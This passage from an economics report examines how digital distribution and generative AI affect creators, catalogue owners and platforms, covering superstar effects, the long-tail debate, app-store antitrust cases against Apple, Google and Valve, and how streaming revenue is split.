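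Music could have improved for reasons other than cheap production, so Waldfogel also checked who was making the successful works. He treated works from outside the traditional companies as ones those companies would have rejected. Between 2000 and 2010, independent labels' share of top-selling albums grew from about 12% to 35%. Independent films' share of box-office and DVD revenue grew from 20% in 2000 to about 40% in 2012. Self-published books were absent from the bestseller lists before Amazon released the Kindle in 2007. By 2014, they made up more than 10% of all bestsellers and over 40% of romance bestsellers.

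These proxies are imperfect. Independent labels rarely paid to get songs on the radio, so their albums had poor prospects, and Waldfogel (2015) found in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* that more albums were succeeding without much radio play. But some independent labels specialise in well-known artists. If artists who could have signed with a major label chose an independent once they no longer needed help with distribution, part of the increase reflects a change of label, and listeners would have had the music anyway. Self-published books are better evidence because many of their authors had no other way into print.

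Luck is a harder problem for the theory. The 2017 paper mentions that cultural markets may have informational cascades, in which a song that starts well attracts listeners because others are already listening. Aguiar and Waldfogel infer a song's quality from its sales, so they can't distinguish a very good song from a lucky one. If luck decides which of several equally good songs becomes the hit, listeners would lose little without it, since another would have taken its place. Success would still be unpredictable, but releasing more songs would not make the best ones better.

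Ratings provide a partial check because they don't depend on sales in the same way. Fewer than 40 films released in 1993 scored 87 or more on Rotten Tomatoes, which converts reviews into a score out of 100. The number has averaged about 80 a year since 2000. In television, each year's 25 best-rated new American series have also improved, according to both critics and IMDb users. Popularity can influence reviewers, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling in the number of highly praised films.

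Waldfogel is less worried than Ershov about how hard it is to find good works. In an example from the 2017 paper, a radio station with 100,000 listeners plays a song ten times to learn whether people like it, which uses up a million listens. A streaming service can test a song on one listener at a time and may need far fewer listens. The total effort of finding good works could therefore have fallen even as releases multiplied, although Waldfogel says the question needs more research.

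He has also wondered whether the boom will last. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he suggested that some of the new books might come from a backlog of manuscripts that authors had been unable to publish, and that this backlog would eventually run out. Television was benefiting from platforms competing to outspend each other, with Netflix alone paying $6 billion for content in a year, and he thought investment might fall once that competition ended.

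### What creators earned

Users can gain from the same releases that reduce each creator's sales. In the logit example, when the catalogue grows from 10 works to 20, all with an appeal of 0, consumer surplus rises by 27%. But the share of people who choose any particular work falls from one in 11 to one in 21, so each creator loses almost half of their sales.

Waldfogel's 2022 chapter uses American tax records to track people who filed as self-employed in the arts, publishing, film and sound recording. Their number grew from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016, and their combined earnings rose from $16 billion to $24 billion after inflation. Their average earnings fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 by 2009 and then stayed there.

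The average is a poor guide to the typical creator, however. Household survey data on actors, musicians, writers and photographers show that earnings in the middle and at the top of each occupation held steady, while those near the bottom fell substantially. This is consistent with many newcomers earning little while established creators earned about as much as before. The survey sorts people by occupation, though, so it probably misses many who write or record in their spare time.

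Much of the money that new songs earn would otherwise go to older ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel calculated what would happen if labels could not predict which songs would succeed, so that a random two-thirds of 2011's new songs went unreleased. The average new song would earn about $10,500 in its first year if only a third came out, and about $9,500 if all did. Tripling the number of new songs would reduce their average revenue by only about 10%, because they would compete mainly with 2 million older tracks. The calculation assumes that a new song takes sales from all other songs in proportion to their popularity. If listeners who want something new rarely consider old songs, new songs take more from one another.

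New creators still depend on platforms for promotion. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery*, a study of Spotify's playlists, estimates that a song's place on Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, was worth $116,000 to $163,000.

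## The case that owners of hits and catalogues keep the value

A playlist can promote only so many songs at a time, and streaming income is very uneven. Spotify says 80 artists each generated more than $10 million in royalties on its service in 2025, and over 1,500 generated more than $1 million. That year, 88% of the 253 million tracks in a report by the data firm Luminate drew fewer than 1,000 streams, and nearly half drew ten or fewer, according to the music site Nialler9. Some economists think income would be uneven whichever platforms distributed the work, because of how people choose among works that cost nothing to copy. If so, the owners of a few popular works are in a strong position, and platforms have to pay for those works.

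### Why a slightly better work can take the whole market

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that superstars are more talented than other performers, but that the gap in success is far larger than the gap in talent. Suppose two singers perform in 1,000-seat halls in a city where more people want tickets than the halls can hold. If fans would pay $50 for the better singer and $45 for the other, the better singer earns $50,000 a night and the other $45,000, a difference of 11%.

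Now suppose both singers sell recordings to 10 million people. Each person wants only one recording, and values the better singer's at $10 and the other's at $9. Copies cost nothing to make, so the weaker singer can cut the price to zero. The better singer can still charge just under $1 and sell to everyone, earning almost $10 million while the other earns nothing. On a streaming service, where both songs cost the listener the same, the better singer doesn't need to cut the price.

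This is the superstar effect, and its size depends on how much listeners agree. Suppose the two recordings cost the same, and personal taste can add as much as $2 to the value of either one, with every amount in that range equally likely. The better singer then gets 75% of listeners. If taste can add as much as $5, the share falls to 60%. Perri (2012) adds in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that a few firms can take most of a market even without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality don't always produce large differences in earnings.

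In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) argues that an artist can become a star without being more talented than others. Adler's explanation is that people enjoy an artist more as they learn more about them, partly by talking to other fans, and it is easier to find someone to talk to about an artist who is already well known. A small early lead, even an accidental one, can therefore grow until one of several equally good singers is a star.

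### The Music Lab experiment

Sales figures can't easily separate these explanations, because each song is released only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this by running the same market several times. The study's website offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free.

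The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people in each. They randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts.

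Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no download counts. A song's market share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them at random in a grid. This made popular songs' popularity more obvious but also gave them a better position on the page, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The typical visitor also listened to only one song and downloaded none, so the results are weak evidence about fandom. The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which also have marketing and press coverage, and they suspect that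 offering only 48 songs weakened it.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, in which visitors saw false download counts that made unpopular songs look popular and popular songs look unpopular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Listeners lose little if luck determines which of several equally good songs becomes a hit, but it also determines which owner gets paid, and a lucky hit earns as much as a deserved one. This favours companies that can release many works and pay to give a few of them an early lead. *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (Elberse, 2008) gives the example of Grand Central Publishing, whose 61 new hardcovers in 2006 made an average gross profit of just under $100,000. Its most heavily marketed title cost $7 million and made nearly $5 million, which leaves about $1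 million for the other 60 books.

### The dispute over the long tail

Elberse, a marketing scholar at Harvard Business School, tested Chris Anderson's long-tail theory on 2006 data from Rhapsody, a subscription music service, and Quickflix, an Australian firm that rented out DVDs by post. Demand at both was heavily concentrated on the top titles.

In *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail*, Anderson (2008) accepted the data but disagreed with how Elberse divided it into head and tail. He defined the head as whatever the largest physical shop would stock, and the tail as everything else.

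| | Rhapsody | Quickflix |
|---|---|---|
| Titles available | 1.05 million tracks | about 16,000 DVDs |
| Share of use going to the top 1% | 32% | 18% |
| Share of use going to the top 10% | 78% | 48% |
| Titles in a large physical shop | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Anderson's head | 32% | 70% |
| Anderson's tail | 68% | 30% |

Two-thirds of Rhapsody's plays went to tracks a Walmart would not have stocked, and more than three-quarters went to a tenth of the catalogue.

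A similar problem affects claims about change over time. Suppose a shop grows from 1,000 titles to 10,000, and its ten best sellers' share of sales falls from 20% to 12%. The top 1% has grown from ten titles to 100, and its share might have risen from 20% to 35%. So whether hits gained or lost share depends on whether they are defined as the top 1% or the top ten titles. Tan and Netessine (2013) found that as Netflix's DVD rental catalogue expanded, the shares of both the top ten and the bottom ten titles fell. Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2010), in *Long Tails vs. Superstars*, attribute both long-tail and superstar effects to the same technology, and complain that researchers lack consistent measures of them.

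Elberse's other findings don't depend on where one draws the line between head and tail. Between 2000 and 2005, the number of home-video titles that sold only a few copies in a given week in the United States almost doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. Quickflix customers who rented from the most obscure tenth of the catalogue were mostly heavy users, who took an average of 50 discs in six months. Only 8% of their rentals came from that tenth, while more than a third came from the most popular tenth. Customers also gave obscure films lower ratings, though this may be because heavy users are harsher judges.

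Elberse also found that the move from discs to downloads cost independent artists market share among the more popular titles, but Waldfogel found that independent labels' share of top-selling albums nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010. Elberse's music data cover only 2005 to 2007 and isolate the effect of the sales channel, so independents could have gained overall for other reasons. *Marginal Revolution's Has “The Long Tail” been refuted? (2008)* objects that comparisons within an existing market miss new genres, such as blogs, that the web made possible.

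The best evidence for owners of hits concerns how hits fare as a catalogue grows. Tan, Netessine and Hitt (2017), in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, estimated that adding 1,000 titles to a DVD rental catalogue raised the market share of the top 1% of titles by 1.96% and cut that of the bottom 1% by 21.29%. These are relative changes, so a top 1% with a 20% share would end up with about 20.4%. Every title lost some demand to the new ones, but hits lost proportionately less. The logit model in the previous section doesn't capture this advantage because it assumes equal proportional losses.

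Better recommendations, however, slightly reduce the concentration of viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, report an experiment on 8.5 million people. They compared subscribers whose recommendations ran on a frozen algorithm with others whose algorithm received 60 days of updates. The updates lowered a standard index of viewing concentration by just 1.2%. They moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, but nearly all of it went to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half gained almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to the recommender's reliance on viewing data, which obscure titles don't generate.

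### What stays scarce

A hit's popularity doesn't guarantee its owner a good share of the money, which depends on who else could supply something as good. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that inventors often earn little because, when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things needed to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. Christensen, whose work Thompson drew on, made a related claim in his law of conservation of attractive profits. When one stage of an industry becomes a commodity and its profits vanish, the chance to earn good profits appears at an adjacent stage.

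Copyright makes it illegal to copy a song, but anyone may write another in the same style. Cheap recording therefore greatly reduced the value of being able to make a passable song, but had little effect on the value of a particular famous one. By Teece's reasoning, the profit should move to whatever a passable song still lacks, which could be a place on a popular service, as Thompson argues, or a name people already know.

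Shapiro stresses the value of the creator's name. He estimates that Taylor Swift's recorded music earned about $300 million in 2024, while her Eras Tour sold over $2 billion of tickets in almost two years. The YouTube star MrBeast lost $80 million on his media businesses in 2024 but made a $20 million profit on chocolate. These examples support the view that fame keeps its value, but a label that owns only an artist's recordings doesn't automatically share in income from tours or other products, so its prospects can be quite different from the artist's.

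### When an owner can threaten to leave

The more a platform would lose without a catalogue, the more it will pay for it. Suppose a streaming service takes in $100 million a month and would lose $40 million of that if one owner withdrew its songs. The owner would earn $10 million from listeners who followed the songs to other services. A deal therefore leaves the two sides $30 million better off in total. If they split that gain evenly, the owner gets $15 million on top of the $10 million it could earn elsewhere, or $25 million. If there were no other services for listeners to move to, the owner would get only $20 million.

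A service that depends on several such owners is even worse off. If losing any one of three catalogues would cost the service $60 million, and each owner bargains separately and could earn nothing elsewhere, each owner gets half of that, $30 million. The service keeps $10 million out of $100 million, even though it deals directly with every user.

An owner's threat to withdraw its works is credible only if many users would cancel, or never join, without those works. The threat is stronger if those users can easily get the works elsewhere and the owner can survive the lost income while the dispute lasts. A label that gets half its revenue from one service takes a large risk by leaving, however much the service would suffer. The owner also needs the legal right to refuse, which it loses if the law lets platforms use a work without permission at a set price. The three major labels meet most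 of these conditions in music, and a studio with a famous game may meet them on Steam. Valve gives better terms to games that have earned more than $10 million, as one would expect if it worried about such studios leaving.

A typical creator gains almost no bargaining power by threatening to leave a platform, because subscribers don't cancel a music service when a track with ten streams disappears. Ten thousand small studios could seriously hurt a store by leaving together, but each would profit by staying and picking up the others' sales.

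A platform that controls what users hear next can also reduce its dependence on large owners, which weakens their threat to withdraw. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, found that the independent labels' share of new-music promotion on Spotify's playlists rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify's own playlists also promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. Aguiar and colleagues think this helps explain why the majors' share of Spotify's royalties fell over the same period.

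### What this view predicts for AI

AI tools can produce a competent song or game, but they can't give it the fans that an established work has gained over many years. On this view, users will rely more on names they recognise as works multiply. Knowledge at Wharton summarises the film-rental study as showing that people faced with a huge choice tend to stick to brands they know. Recommendation systems should reinforce the habit, because they have no viewing data for a new work. Franchise owners can use the same cheap tools, so new entrants gain no lasting cost advantage. Sequels, back catalogues and the rights to famous characters and voices should become more valuable, while the average newcomer earns little or nothing.

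Shapiro expects sports rights, the biggest franchises and the biggest stars to remain profitable in themselves, and most other media to become marketing for something else. He also argues that the internet mainly disrupted distribution, closing record shops and video rental chains while affecting labels and studios indirectly, whereas generative AI directly affects the making of content. Catalogue owners who survived the internet may therefore be less able to withstand AI. Background music is clearly vulnerable, because a listener who wants something quiet to study to may not care whose recording it is. If many listeners accept generated tracks instead, a service could lose a catalogue with fewer cancellations, and the price its owner could charge would fall.

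The music market already contradicts the strongest form of the prediction, that newcomers gain nothing. Shapiro estimates that independent artists get almost 30% of Spotify's streams, up from 10% in 2017. But "independent" doesn't mean new or small, and Mulligan (2026) writes in *Atomised concentration* that the major labels are losing share while small independents find it ever harder to reach a large audience.

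## The case that platform rules and weak law explain the concentration

A small game studio or an independent musician has no famous catalogue to withdraw, so it usually has to accept a platform's terms. The law professor Rebecca Giblin and the writer Cory Doctorow argue that those terms explain why platforms keep so much of the money. In The Irish Times' *Big tech shakedown* (2022), an interview about their book, Doctorow says that large firms use law and technology to corral audiences, and can then take whatever creators have of value. They call this chokepoint capitalism and picture the market as an hourglass, with buyers at one end, creators at the other and one company at the neck.

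On this view, abundance doesn't concentrate value by itself. Email carries a huge amount of writing, but no company controls access to it. Thompson himself points out that email providers compete and that anyone can set up a server. A newsletter writer who has the readers' addresses can change providers and keep the readers. An iPhone developer whose customers all pay through Apple would find it much harder to leave and keep those customers.

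The argument is mainly about take rates and why rivals don't undercut them. It does little to explain inequality among creators, since payment rules can't explain why most tracks on a streaming service have hardly any listeners.

*Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (Tang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to video and social media. YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their videos, but it can cut them off for breaking unpublished rules, and its notices don't identify the rule. Tang compares these creators to Uber drivers and thinks they need something like labour law, including collective bargaining, more than stronger copyright.

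Tang also gives an example of how strict law could help the largest platforms. To run ads on videos containing other people's music, YouTube bought licences from the major rights holders and built Content ID, software that recognises copyrighted material. Few newcomers can afford either, so a law requiring all platforms to have such systems would protect the companies that already have them.

### How the rules work

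App stores have often required developers to use the store's own payment system for purchases inside an app. Suppose an app sells a $10 subscription, the store takes 30% and an ordinary card processor would charge 3%. The developer keeps $7 through the store and $9.70 through its own website, so the developer and the user could both gain from a website price between $7.22 and $10. But users are unlikely to learn about the lower price if the store bans steering, which means telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere.

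A price parity rule stops a creator from selling more cheaply on another platform. If a studio sells a $20 game through a store that takes 30%, it receives $14. A new store that took only 10% could offer the game for $15.56 and pay the studio the same amount. Under a parity rule, the game has to cost $20 in both stores. The studio would earn $18 on each sale in the new store, but the lower fee would give buyers no reason to shop there. The older store also risks less by raising its fee, because a studio that raises its price to compensate has to do so everywhere.

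Some platforms make purchases hard to move. Audible, Amazon's audiobook shop, puts a digital lock on every title it sells, whether or not the author wants one. Doctorow explains in Publishers Weekly's *We Wrote a Book About Why Audible Won't Sell Our Book* that listeners who change shops must give up their old audiobooks or manage two libraries with different tools. Someone who has bought 60 audiobooks at $15 each can keep using the $900 collection in the old app, so the barrier to changing is the nuisance of using two apps. Giblin told The Markup, a news site, that Spotify has a similar hold over listeners who can't easily export their playlists.

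Authors who depend on such a shop can also find it hard to check what it owes them. Giblin and Doctorow's (2022) article *Chokepoint Capitalism* describes how independent authors on Audible began to see negative sales in 2020, because listeners were returning more audiobooks than they bought. Audible reported only net sales, so the authors couldn't tell how many copies they had sold and how many had been returned.

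Self-preferencing means a platform favours its own products over those of the creators it serves. The reviews site Yelp has long complained that Google puts its own local listings ahead of better ones. Fees can have the same effect. A music service that sells a $10 subscription inside an iPhone app pays Apple $3, while any commission on Apple Music stays within Apple.

### Epic's cases against Apple and Google

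In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, added its own payment option to the game. Apple and Google removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued both. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal monopoly claims against Apple but ordered Apple to let developers add links and buttons to other ways to pay.

Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged a commission on purchases made through them. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), Apple took 27% of whatever a user bought within seven days of tapping a link, or 12% from small developers and on subscriptions after the first year. After paying a card processor, a developer kept no more from a linked sale than from an in-app one. The judge later found that only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use links by May 2024. In April 2025 she held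 Apple in wilful contempt of her order and barred any commission on linked purchases.

The table compares what a developer keeps from a link purchase at each fee with the $7 kept from a $10 in-app purchase at 30%. It assumes the link purchase is also $10 and that card costs are 3%. Some buyers give up when they have to leave the app, so the last column shows the share of buyers a developer could lose before links earned less than in-app purchases.

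| Fee on linked purchases | Developer keeps | Buyers it can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (January 2024 to April 2025) | $7.00 | None |
| 0% (since May 2025) | $9.70 | 28% |
| 15% (Apple's proposal, August 2026) | $8.20 | 15% |

The zero rate may not last. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on fees went too far. Apple may charge what is genuinely necessary to support the links once the lower court approves a rate. Apple has proposed 15% for most apps, 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small developers, while Epic says Apple's own figures don't justify any fee. The judge has not yet set a rate.

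The Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's appeal, with oral argument on 11 January 2027. The question is whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that didn't mention the conduct at issue. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft are also supporting Epic. A win could allow Apple to charge something close to 27% again, but it wouldn't establish that 27% was a fair price.

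Epic did better against Google. EFF's *Epic Games v. Google* (2025), a case summary from a digital-rights group, describes Epic's challenge to Google's rule that apps use its payment service for in-app purchases. Android phones had always allowed other app stores, but Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling them. A jury found in 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and in October 2024 the judge ordered Google to carry rival stores in its Play Store and share its catalogue of apps with them.

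In late 2025 Google and Epic proposed a settlement under which Google would not have had to carry rival app stores. They had also agreed on an $800 million business partnership. The economist Nancy Rose told the court that the settlement was unlikely to help rivals overcome their network-effect disadvantage soon enough, according to a report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, which left the 2024 order in force.

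*Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that rival stores can now appear in the American Play Store if they pay $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. They can also list the Play Store's American apps, except those whose developers opt out. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the judge gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that made these stores harder to install. Google had begun lowering its own fees in June. The blogger John Gruber, whom Tsai also quotes, guesses that all the big app developers, except perhaps the game makers, will opt out of the rival stores.

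### The cases against Valve

Valve doesn't control the devices its customers use, and PC owners can install any store they like, so the claims against it focus on its contracts. In April 2021 the publisher Wolfire Games and two consumers sued in the United States, alleging that Valve required publishers to sell Steam keys, the codes that unlock a game on Steam, in other shops at the same price as on Steam.

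A judge first dismissed the publishers' claims, finding that Valve's fee appeared "commensurate with the Steam Platform's value to game publishers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuit filed against Valve*. The publishers amended their complaint, and the same judge let it proceed in May 2022. A&O Shearman's *Game Developers Win Class Certification In Valve Antitrust Case* (2024) puts the certified class at about 32,000 developers. Their jury trial begins on 17 May 2027 and should last three weeks, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve is officially going to court*. Players who had agreed to arbitration have had less success, as a federal judge refused to stop the closure of nearly 15,000 of their claims, according to Law360's *Valve Order Allows 15K Antitrust Arbitrations To Be Closed*.

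The British case covers more of Valve's rules. Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Vicki Shotbolt Class Representative Limited v Valve Corporation* (2026) lists three allegations: that publishers can't offer better terms elsewhere, that in-game purchases on Steam must go through Valve's payment system, and that the commission is excessive and raises prices for players. The payment rule matters because add-ons such as expansions and costumes now bring in more than half of PC game revenue. The claim is for up to £656 million on behalf of about 14 million people, or roughly £47 each. In January 2026 the tribunal allowed the case to proceed over Valve's objections, without deciding whether the allegations are true. In the Netherlands, a foundation filed a €220 million claim in June 2026, according to NL Times' *Dutch gamers file €220 million claim against Valve* (2026).

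Valve has a reasonable argument for price parity on Steam keys. It takes no commission on keys that publishers sell elsewhere, but still hosts the game and delivers updates. If other shops could always sell keys more cheaply, players could use Steam's services while paying Valve nothing. That argument doesn't justify a rule covering versions of a game that don't use Steam, so whether Valve's rule is justified depends largely on how far it extends in practice.

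### Laws written for platforms

Court cases take years and bind only the companies involved. The EU's Digital Markets Act instead sets rules in advance for companies designated as gatekeepers. It restricts all the practices described above: compulsory payment systems, steering bans, parity rules and self-preferencing. It also gives users the right to take their data elsewhere, but not the books or games they have bought. The first gatekeepers, designated in 2023, included Apple, Google and Amazon but not Valve.

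In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers from steering users to offers outside the App Store. Apple's new EU terms followed in August 2026, with a 26% commission on in-app purchases. After Japan's smartphone law took full effect in December 2025, Apple opened iPhones there to other app stores and also set its standard commission, including payment processing, at 26%.

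Britain has moved more slowly. In October 2025 the CMA gave Apple's and Google's mobile platforms "strategic market status", which lets it impose rules on them but doesn't itself change any fee. The same month, the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled in a separate case that Apple had overcharged developers, and put a fair commission on app sales at 17.5%. It also found that developers had passed half the overcharge on to customers. At the usual 30%, the overcharge on a £10 app is £1.25, and the buyer pays about 62p of that. Apple said it would appeal. Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle a similar claim by British app developers, who had sought more than £1 billion, according to Law360's *Google To Pay £260M To End UK Play Store Collective Action*.

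### Fees for a service that users choose

The platforms say that their commissions pay for security, hosting, payment processing and access to a large audience. Charging for the audience causes the most trouble in court. An accountant can estimate the cost of reviewing an app or delivering a download, but an audience may be worth far more than the platform spent to attract it. A shopping centre charges higher rent when more people walk past, and few people think it should charge only for cleaning and electricity. The appeals court's limit on Apple's link fee is much closer to the cost of the service than to the value of the audience.

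The platforms also say that users are free to go elsewhere. Valve's head, Gabe Newell, said in June 2026 that customers have "enormous choice" about where to buy games (Carcasole, 2026, *Valve Boss Gabe Newell Says Players Have "Enormous Choice"*). In its complaint, Wolfire blames Valve's conduct for the failure of rival stores from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The GamesRadar+ article suggests a simpler reason, that those stores were dreadful.

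Thompson also argues that consumers choose an aggregator because it serves them better, whereas American antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers. He thinks regulators who look for a company that has seized control of supply will therefore misunderstand how an aggregator became dominant, and that this affects the choice of remedies too. He told Wu that Google was already dominant when it signed its default-search contracts. If so, banning them wouldn't undo its dominance.

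Thompson's distinction between platforms and aggregators makes the reply weaker for phones. He considers a platform essential to the businesses built on it, as Windows is to a Windows program, and an aggregator merely convenient, because people can visit a website without Google. The App Store has been essential for most iPhone owners because they have never had another store to choose.

He is also closer to Giblin and Doctorow than he first appears, because he too expects an aggregator's power over its suppliers to grow once its rivals have gone. In the essay excerpted by Equitable Growth, one remedy he suggests is interoperability, which means requiring a company to let other firms' products work with its own. According to Melcher, Giblin and Doctorow propose a stronger version in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, along with transparency rights and minimum wages for creative work.

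### What the fee changes show

Most of the large reductions in take rates have come from legal pressure. A judge ordered Apple to cut its fee on American links from 27% to nothing, and its 26% rates in Europe and Japan followed new laws. Apple halved its commission for small developers in 2021 without an order, but Epic was already suing it. This is good evidence that the law can change take rates, and that competition between app stores had not done so.

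However, lowering the commission from 30% to 26% raises the developer's share only from 70% to 74%, an increase of less than 6%. If most developers keep selling through Apple at that rate when they could use other stores, the audience and convenience are probably worth more to them than Giblin and Doctorow's account implies.

The evidence isn't yet strong enough to support that conclusion. Developers' refusal to use links at a 27% fee shows only that they saw no financial gain in it. The period with a 0% fee is a better test, but developers must still offer Apple's payment system alongside their own, and some may not want to build a web shop when the fee could return in 2027. Rose's warning about network effects also applies. If rules kept rivals small for a decade, developers could stay put for years after the rules had gone because the users were still there.

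Lower fees may also do more for developers than for buyers. A November 2025 study that Apple commissioned from the consultancy Analysis Group found that EU developers who paid lower commissions had kept or raised the price of about nine in ten products. Apple has a stake in that finding, and the study covered a short period, but the British tribunal's estimate also implies that buyers would receive only part of any saving.

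Steam is the hardest case for the legal explanation. PC owners have always been free to install another store, and Valve still takes 30% from most games. If Valve's price-parity rule is as broad as the plaintiffs say, it could explain why cheaper stores haven't drawn players away with lower prices. But if the rule covers only Steam keys, a studio can already sell a separate version for less elsewhere. Most studios are reluctant to do so, which would then suggest that players value Steam itself.

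## Who got the money in recorded music

Music went digital before books, films or games, so it has the longest record for testing the four views. If aggregators capture the value, the streaming services' share of listeners' spending should have grown. If the value stays with the owners of hits and catalogues, the major labels should have kept their share.

### From discs to subscriptions

Before 2000, Americans heard new music mostly on the radio and bought it on disc. A few major labels made about 93% of sales in 1990, and they supplied thousands of small outlets. Aguiar and colleagues count roughly 12,000 radio stations and 8,000 record stores in that period.

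Napster ended that. In 2021 dollars, American recorded-music revenue fell from $23 billion in 1999 to $7.4 billion in 2014, and Warner lost money in six of the seven years from 2005 to 2011. Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003, gave people a legal way to buy music online, but it sold songs individually for 99 cents, so anyone who wanted one song no longer had to buy the album.

Subscriptions reversed the decline in recorded music revenue. American income from paid streaming rose from $0.8 billion in 2014 to $9.5 billion in 2021, which brought total American revenue to its highest level since 2008, though still well below the 1999 peak. Worldwide, revenue rose from a low of $13.1 billion in 2014 to more than $30 billion for the first time in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026*. *Global Music Report 2026*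 (2026), from the record companies' trade body IFPI, puts streaming at over $22 billion, or 69.6% of the total, which implies a total of nearly $32 billion. That is about 140% more than in 2014, but American consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, so the real increase is under 80%.

The number of tracks has grown much faster than revenue. Distributors delivered an average of 106,000 new tracks a day to streaming services in 2025, up from 99,000 in 2024, according to Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026). The number of tracks available grew by 37.9 million, or about 18%, while streams grew by 9.6% and global revenue by about 7%. The average track therefore earned less than in 2024.

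That average makes dilution look greater than it is, because a track that nobody plays takes no money from anyone else. Tracks with 100 streams or fewer accounted for 86% of the increase, and about 55 million of the 253 million tracks on the services had no streams in 2025.

### What shops kept, and what services keep

Showing that value moved to the platforms requires knowing how much the shops used to keep. In 2004 the Almighty Institute of Music Retail, a market research firm, published a breakdown of the price of a $15.99 CD. The shop got $4.69, the distributor $0.90 and the manufacturer $0.80. The performer got $1.60 and the songwriters and publishers $0.82, which left about $7.18 for the label's overheads, marketing, other recording costs and profit. The table scales these figures to 10 units of spending and compares them with the CMA's figures for British streaming.

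| Out of every 10 spent | CD, US, 2004 ($) | Streaming, UK, 2021 (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, distributor and manufacturer, or streaming service | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Songwriters and publishers | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| Label, after paying the performer | 4.49 | 3.90 |
| Performer | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The comparison is rough because the CD column uses a list price, though big chains often sold discs for less, and the streaming column assumes that the performer has an average major-label contract. Still, it does not suggest that streaming services take more of each sale than the shops and their suppliers did. Songwriters gained most, and the label's share shrank a little.

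More of that share now ends up as profit. The CD shop made 80 cents on the $15.99, or 5%, because rent and staff used up the rest of its share. In the third quarter of 2026, Spotify had revenue of €4.969 billion and a gross margin of 33.0%, which is the portion of revenue left after direct costs, mostly royalties (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Q3 2026*). Operating expenses were €967 million (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*), which leaves about €670 million, or 13.5% of revenue.

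Spotify keeps about a third of its revenue, much as record shops did, but turns far more of it into profit. It spreads its costs over 788 million users, while a chain of shops had to pay rent in every town. This is the part of Thompson's argument that music supports best, and comparing only take rates would miss it.

Spotify lost money in most years until the mid-2020s, then made an operating profit of $2.5 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify hits 290m paid subscribers in Q4*. Short-run profit figures need some care, because a fall in Spotify's share price raised its reported profit by reducing the payroll taxes it owed on employees' shares, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 42% lower than a year earlier, mainly because of lower financial income and higher income tax, which have little to do with what musicians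 are paid.

Gross margin is a better guide. Spotify's rose from 31.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33.0% in the first quarter of 2026 (Spotify 2026). On annual revenue of around €20 billion, that increase is worth about €280 million a year. The aggregator view predicts such a rise, but some of it may come from Spotify's podcasts, audiobooks and advertising.

Spotify says it pays out two-thirds of its music revenue, according to That Eric Alper's *Spotify Paid Out Record $11 Billion To Music Industry In 2025* (2026). Its total revenue in 2025 was about €17 billion, or $19 billion, and the $11 billion it paid out is a little under 60% of that. Both figures can be right only if Spotify counts between $2 billion and $3 billion of its revenue as something other than music.

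### How the majors secured their terms

Daniel Ek co-founded Spotify in 2006, and it took him a lot of persuading to get all the major labels to license their music. According to Aguiar and colleagues, the labels received ownership stakes, advance payments and negotiated royalty rates in return. The stakes meant that if streaming destroyed the market for discs, the labels would own part of what replaced it.

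An advance in a streaming licence is a minimum payment. If a service pays a label $16 million in advance and the label's songs earn only $10 million that year, the label keeps the other $6 million, which isn't tied to any particular song. If the songs earn $20 million, the service pays another $4 million. The label therefore shares in the service's success, while the service carries most of the risk of failure.

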